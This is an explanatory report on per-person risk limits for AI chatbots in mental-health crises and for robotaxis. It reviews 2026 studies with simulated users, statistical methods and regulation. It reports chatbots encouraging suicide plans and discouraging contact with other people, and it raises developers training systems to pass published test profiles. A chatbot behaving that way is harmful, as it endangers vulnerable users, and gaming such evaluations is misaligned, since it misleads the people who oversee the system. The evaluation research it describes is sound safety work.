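In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, chatbots' behavior varied widely with the simulated user. They behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They behaved better with healthy users who had the same six aims.

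Liao and colleagues counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging a suicide plan or discouraging contact with other people. They tested four general chatbots and four set-ups of companion apps, built for friendship or emotional support. The table gives the average count per 20-exchange conversation.

| Simulated person | Companion apps, thinking about suicide | Companion apps, planning it | General chatbots, thinking about suicide | General chatbots, planning it |
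|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Boy, 17 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Woman, 26 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

With companion apps, the 26-year-old woman received the most harmful responses while thinking about suicide and the fewest while planning it. A developer who picked her as the worst case based on the earlier stage would have missed the danger to the widow.

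#### How far to trust the scores

Bentley and colleagues have the best evidence that a language model can score these conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the scoring model and their consensus was 0.81. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the correlation between the scoring model's ratings and a doctor's was only 0.49, but the correlation between two doctors' ratings was lower, at 0.41. The expert review in Liao and colleagues' study supports the definitions, but it doesn't show that the model applies them correctly, because the experts did not rate the conversations.

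The evidence is less consistent on whether the simulated users are realistic. Doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study rated their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average, but they saw one exchange at a time and few reported a specialty. Bentley and colleagues' raters, who were mental health professionals and read whole conversations, gave mixed ratings.

Simulated people may be too alike even if each one seems realistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. At high scores on a depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for real people. One real patient may sleep badly and lose interest in things, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate.

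The lack of variation among simulated patients is a serious weakness for checking a per-person limit, because the people at highest risk may be unlike the average patient. Repeating the test does not fix this. To show that a profile's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 90,000 for 30 profiles. Software can run that many, but the developer might only be testing the same average patient 3,000 times. In interviews, basing the simulations on real people's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

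The 2026 studies ran far fewer repeats. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran three conversations for each pairing of a profile and a chatbot. If none of the three contains a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. With the ten repeats in Liao and colleagues' study, it could be as high as 26%. These studies can compare chatbots by pooling many conversations, but they cannot show that a chatbot is safe for a particular profile.

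Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared simulated users with real ones. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally use at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Simulated users did better than real ones and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would fail. The chatbots are now old, but newer models would not necessarily make simulated users more realistic.

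### From test failures to yearly risk

To compare a test result with a per-person limit, the developer has to convert it into a yearly risk. For a profile $h$,

$$R_h = n_h \times f_h \times q_h ,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of relevant encounters a year, $f_h$ is the share in which the system fails, and $q_h$ is the chance that a failure causes a death.

If a teenager has 20 conversations a year with a chatbot, all during a mental health crisis, and the chatbot fails in 10% of them, the teenager receives two bad responses a year. The result depends on $q_h$.

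| Chance that a failure causes a death | Yearly risk in micromorts | Within a limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | No |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | Exactly at the limit |
| 1 in 200,000 | 10 | Yes |

The developer can estimate $n_h$ from usage records, although OpenAI's published estimates of how many users are in distress each week don't show how often the same people return. Simulations give a rough value for $f_h$. It may be too high if the simulated user tries to provoke failures, as in Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, or too low if real conversations last longer than the simulated ones and the chatbot gets worse as they go on.

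The least known factor is $q_h$. Researchers cannot ethically measure it by giving people in crisis bad responses and counting how many die. Total deaths can rule out very high values. If a million people each received one bad response and 1 in 100 died as a result, the 10,000 extra deaths would probably show up in national statistics. But a value of 1 in 2,000 would mean 500 deaths, and 1 in 200,000 would mean five. Either number could be hard to distinguish from suicides that would have happened anyway.

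People also don't always act on what a chatbot tells them. In Bean and colleagues' study, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answers. Some people would presumably ignore bad advice too, which lowers $q_h$. But the participants were only imagining the symptoms, and someone in a real crisis might be easier or harder to influence.

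The values of $f_h$ and $q_h$ must also use the same definition of failure. Claude Sonnet 5, the safest chatbot in Liao and colleagues' tests, showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations and five or more in 10.0%. A developer could count either as a failure. The broader definition includes milder cases, so its chance of death per failure should be lower. Combining the 10.0% rate with a chance of death estimated under the broader definition would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

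#### Multiplying cautious estimates

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining 95% upper limits for each uncertain factor, as a developer might do to be safe, makes the result more pessimistic than intended. Suppose tests have found no failures, and a separate study of failures has found no deaths. If every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, multiplying the two upper limits gives a figure 2.25 times the correct 95% limit for the product of the rates. The true product has only a 0.8% chance of exceeding that figure, instead of 5%.

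This extra caution makes comparisons misleading because a profile with few tests will look more dangerous than one with many. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all the available information and the full range of plausible values instead of a single upper limit. The developer could then report the chance that each profile is over the limit. But for $q_h$, that chance would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions.

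### Precursor events

Auditors can also count precursor events, warning signs that come before some deaths but are much more common than deaths. An example might be a chatbot response that agrees with a user's suicide plan.

Counting precursor events can reveal a breach much faster than counting deaths. Suppose there are 1,000 precursor events for every death. In group B, the limit then corresponds to 1,000 events a year. If an auditor needs nine years of data on deaths to detect that the group is at twice the limit, about three days of data on precursor events would be enough.

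Weilnhammer and colleagues offer some evidence that early warning signs matter within a conversation, because a concerning response can influence later ones. They found the first response that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer one and continued the conversation. The chatbot's next five responses scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in the original version. The effect was small, and the experiment did not link it to injuries or deaths.

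The main difficulty is estimating the ratio of precursor events to deaths. If a whole service causes two deaths in a year, the 95% range for the expected number of deaths is about 0.2 to 7.2, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 30. It is even less certain for a small group. The ratio can also change when the developer updates the model. If an update removed 90% of the bad responses but left the ones most likely to kill, the count of precursor events would fall by 90% while deaths stayed almost the same. Training a chatbot to reduce the count could have this effect, because mild failures may be easier to remove.

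Reports from users can reveal harms that nobody thought to count. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. The most common type of problem was difficulty controlling one's own behaviour. Posts like these can suggest new profiles and precursor events, but they cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many users they represent. They also leave out people who are too isolated or ill to post.

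### Who should choose the profiles

The choice of profiles can decide whether a service passes. In the medicines example, a developer that tested "a user over 65" would report 20 micromorts, while one that tested the rare combination of illnesses would report 1,100. Developers have a reason to prefer broad descriptions, so they should not make the final choice of profiles.

The profiles in the 2026 studies came from different sources. Bentley and colleagues, who all work for the mental health company Spring Health, used profiles written by clinicians. The company also invited public comments on the wider test, including from people with experience of mental illness. Weilnhammer and colleagues used profiles written by three psychiatrists. One works for Microsoft and another is a paid consultant to the company, whose Copilot chatbot was not tested. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for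 Singapore's media and technology regulator, based their profiles partly on a local study of suicides. Their simulated users speak in ways common in Singapore, so a regulator elsewhere would have to adapt them.

Dawid suggests that legislation could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should consider. This would stop developers from choosing whichever grouping makes them look safest. The law could also set a minimum group size, which would make the results easier to check but could hide the risk to smaller groups.

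Developers can train their systems to handle published profiles and neglect other cases. A regulator could therefore publish the characteristics but let an independent body write the profiles and keep some of them secret. That body could base new profiles on complaints, deaths, and the records of real patients who consent.

Some people will still not fit any profile. Dawid mentions that people could appeal if an assessment left out something relevant about them, but they would have to argue for including it. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to do that, so relatives, doctors and patient groups should be able to propose profiles too.

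## Self-driving vehicles and the risk to each kind of road user

Robotaxis endanger many people who are not customers, and governments are now writing the safety criteria the cars will have to meet. Police and companies also record whom a car injures, which gives auditors better data than they have for chatbots. An auditor can therefore compare the risks to pedestrians, cyclists and passengers without relying on simulated people.

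### Fewer deaths in total

Many in the industry argue that a fleet is safe enough if it causes less harm per mile than human drivers. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry made a version of this a condition for licensing, requiring automated driving to promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers call this criterion *positive risk balance*.

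Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a legal scholar, accept it as a minimum in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Their objection is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they imagine total road deaths falling by half while pedestrian deaths double. With invented numbers, that could look like this:

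| Deaths over the same distance | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Risk can move between road users without anyone intending it. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent for a self-driving car that chooses its position within a lane. If the car had a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, it would lower the total risk by driving closer to the small car, since a crash with the small car would probably be less severe. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars without the drivers' consent. Goodall adds that if poorer people own most of the small, cheap cars, a similar rule for following distances could look like discrimination.

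Supporters of early deployment reply that delay also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying self-driving cars once they are 10% better than human drivers. Waymo points to a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

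This is a strong reply to anyone who would give each group a veto. In the table, keeping the fleet off the road would save 20 pedestrians, but 70 other people would die. But a regulator usually has more than two options. It could let the fleet operate and require lower speeds near crossings, which might keep most of the benefit. Koopman and Widen expect the public to object to any pattern of deaths that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths have fallen. The case for early deployment is also weaker for cars that start out more dangerous than human drivers, because the people they kill gain nothing from the safer cars that follow.

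### What each criterion limits

Positive risk balance resembles an older French rule for railways, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". Under that rule, a new transport system may not carry more total risk than an equivalent existing one. If $A_g$ is the expected harm from the fleet to group $g$ and $H_g$ is the harm human drivers would cause it over the same distance, both criteria amount to

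$$\sum_g A_g \le \sum_g H_g .$$

In 2020, a European Commission expert group went further and recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm than under human driving, even if total harm falls. This is a group limit with human driving as the benchmark, and it requires $A_g \le H_g$ for every group. The fleet in the table passes the first test but fails this one, because 40 pedestrian deaths exceed the 20 under human driving.

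*Minimum endogenous mortality*, a criterion from German railway engineering, limits the risk to one person. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it alongside the French rule. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children aged 5 to 15, which it puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most 5% of this to anyone's risk:

$$0.05 \times \frac{2}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ a year.}$$

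The 5% allows for about 20 such systems in one person's life. The limit is a tenth of HSE's ceiling for the public, so the crossing guard who bears a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from robotaxis would be at ten times the limit.

| Criterion | What it limits | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good overall | Total risk from a transport system | An equivalent existing system |
| Positive risk balance | Total harm from automated driving | Human drivers in comparable conditions |
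| No increase for any category | Harm to each kind of road user | Current harm to that kind of road user |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Risk that one system adds to one person | Lowest death rate of any age group |

A limit on one person's risk can also go wrong if it counts all the risk from robotaxis instead of only the risk they add beyond that of existing traffic. If human drivers would expose the guard to a risk of 5 in 10,000, the limit would forbid a fleet that cuts that risk to a fifth.

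The criteria that use human drivers as a benchmark depend on a fair comparison. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking to its cars, which prevents many crashes, and then a computer driver, which causes some. Although the computer driver has made the company's cars less safe, they may still be safer than the average human-driven car, because many human-driven cars lack automatic emergency braking.

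Koopman and Widen would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include positive risk balance, limits on individual risk and limits on patterns of harm.

### The British draft principles

Britain is writing its criteria under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from 17 June to 9 September. The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The department considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

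Two of the draft's ten principles concern particular groups. The sixth is that vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as cyclists, children and disabled people.

The draft sets no numerical limit for any group and does not define "disproportionate". The department is stricter in its explanation, where it writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. A fleet that raised the risk to cyclists by 5% and halved it for everyone else would fail that test, but its maker could argue that it complied with the sixth principle.

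The department also decided against an overall numerical target. It argues that early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a fleet meets one, that a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and that crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

The first argument is convincing for deaths. Koopman and Widen put the British rate at one death per 192 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 576 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than that. To show the same for a group that suffers a quarter of all deaths, it would need 2.3 billion miles without a death in that group. Injuries are much more common, so a target for injuries to pedestrians or cyclists would be easier to check.

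The draft relies on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, rather than a target. A planned United Nations regulation uses a similar standard, and the department expects it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) identify a gap in this approach. The UN's existing models of a competent and careful driver cover events such as another car cutting in, where avoiding a crash benefits everyone, but give little guidance when people's interests conflict.

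Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, with a passenger in a hurry and road markings that forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the traffic rules. This does not settle how much extra risk to the cyclist, if any, saving the passenger time could justify.

#### Who answered, and what they wanted measured

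The Department for Transport's summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 replies. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Opponents argued that the UN regulation already dealt with fairness or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. Many respondents worried that the cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users, small children or people with darker skin. Eleven replies came from safety and road user groups, but none came from a disability group.

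Several respondents wanted companies to break down incident data by type of road user. Some also wanted reports of near misses, which a number of companies opposed as neither useful nor practical.

The draft requires the government to publish a yearly assessment of whether the vehicles meet the Act's two aims. Both aims concern overall safety, and the draft does not require separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists or other road users. The department says it is still developing its approach to monitoring. Lightwood (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the final principles for approval in 2027.

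### Crash rates for each kind of road user

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash data for a driverless fleet, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company compares the number of its crashes that injured someone with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes per 100 million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
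|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 2.6 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 3.3 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 2.9 | 82% (63% to 92%) |

Waymo's page gives no intervals for these groups. The intervals in the table come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the expected numbers as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The fleet still appears to be much safer for all three groups, and the results are strong evidence against a transfer of risk to any of them as a whole.

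The figures leave out crashes in which the Waymo car touched nobody, such as when a cyclist falls while swerving to avoid it, although the human benchmark leaves them out too. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show whether the cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Because the figures are rates per mile, they also do not show the yearly risk to one person, such as a courier who cycles around central San Francisco all day.

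Many smaller groups are impossible to judge. By the 3/n rule, a fleet that has had no crashes with a group can be shown to be no worse for that group only if human drivers would have caused at least three. Human drivers would be expected to have 93 pedestrian crashes, so any group that suffers less than about 3% of them cannot be judged this way. Suppose wheelchair users suffer 1%, or about 0.9 crashes. If Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to them as human drivers, there would be a 16% chance of no such crash in 271 million miles. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

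Results can differ between places too. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in one of them, Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other.

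There is less public data on other companies. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that the crash reports companies file with the US regulator don't include miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, but this cannot show whether any group's risk has risen. For example, rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Yet Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end crashes than expected, and their share rose only because other types fell further.

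### Failures that affect one group

Some known failures have mainly endangered one kind of person. In 2023 a Tesla with its driving automation switched on hit and injured a child who was getting off a school bus. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children, a kind of near miss that does not appear in a table of injury crashes.

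Emergency crews have also had problems. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation that linked one driver-assistance system to at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and one death. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody definitively showed that these delays had injured anyone. The Tenderloin's unusually high number of emergency calls probably explains much of the concentration there.

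These cases show that a defect can put one group at particular risk, but not that the group is in more danger than it would be with human drivers, who also hit children and emergency vehicles. The US regulator does not need that comparison to act. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for patterns of harm that it can link to a defect, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall safety record. This gives small groups some protection, though often only after someone has been hurt.

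### Planning who bears the risk

Developers can also design a car's path planner to account for how risk is distributed among road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes such a planner, which goes through four stages at each time step.

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
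2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists.
3. It scores the remaining paths on risk, travel time and comfort.
4. It follows the path with the lowest score until the next time step.

The risk to a person is the chance of a collision multiplied by its expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the most dangerous moment of the path. Harm depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and on whether the person has a vehicle around them. The planner ignores age and sex. It combines the risks into

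$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B\,(J_B - J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M .$$

Here $J_B$ is the average risk, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and $J_M$ reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the highest risks, their planner put pedestrians and cyclists in much less danger, while the risk to the car stayed similar. However, in the crashes that occurred, other road users suffered about the same harm with both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated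 road users did not react to the car.

The equality term has the same flaw as other limits on gaps between groups, because it can favor a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives another driver a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, in small units, and a second path gives them 4 and 5. If the terms have equal weights and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the first path scores 3 for the average plus 4 for the difference, or 7. The second scores 4.5 plus 1, or 5.5. The planner prefers the lower score, so it would choose the second path, which endangers the driver more and doesn't help the cyclist.

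The maximum acceptable risk avoids this problem, but it applies to one path at a time, so it does not limit the yearly risk to a cyclist whom robotaxis often overtake. Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to decide the threshold and the weights.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines how planners estimate risk. It argues that recent planners consider risk only from the car's perspective, and that minimising the risk from that perspective may increase it from other people's. The paper's planner can switch to the perspective of any road user. In tests, the risk from the car's perspective generally differed from the risk from another road user's, and the car drove more cautiously when other people would find its actions hard to predict. For example, a cyclist who cannot tell whether a car is about to pull out may swerve into danger, even if the car is already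 set to wait.
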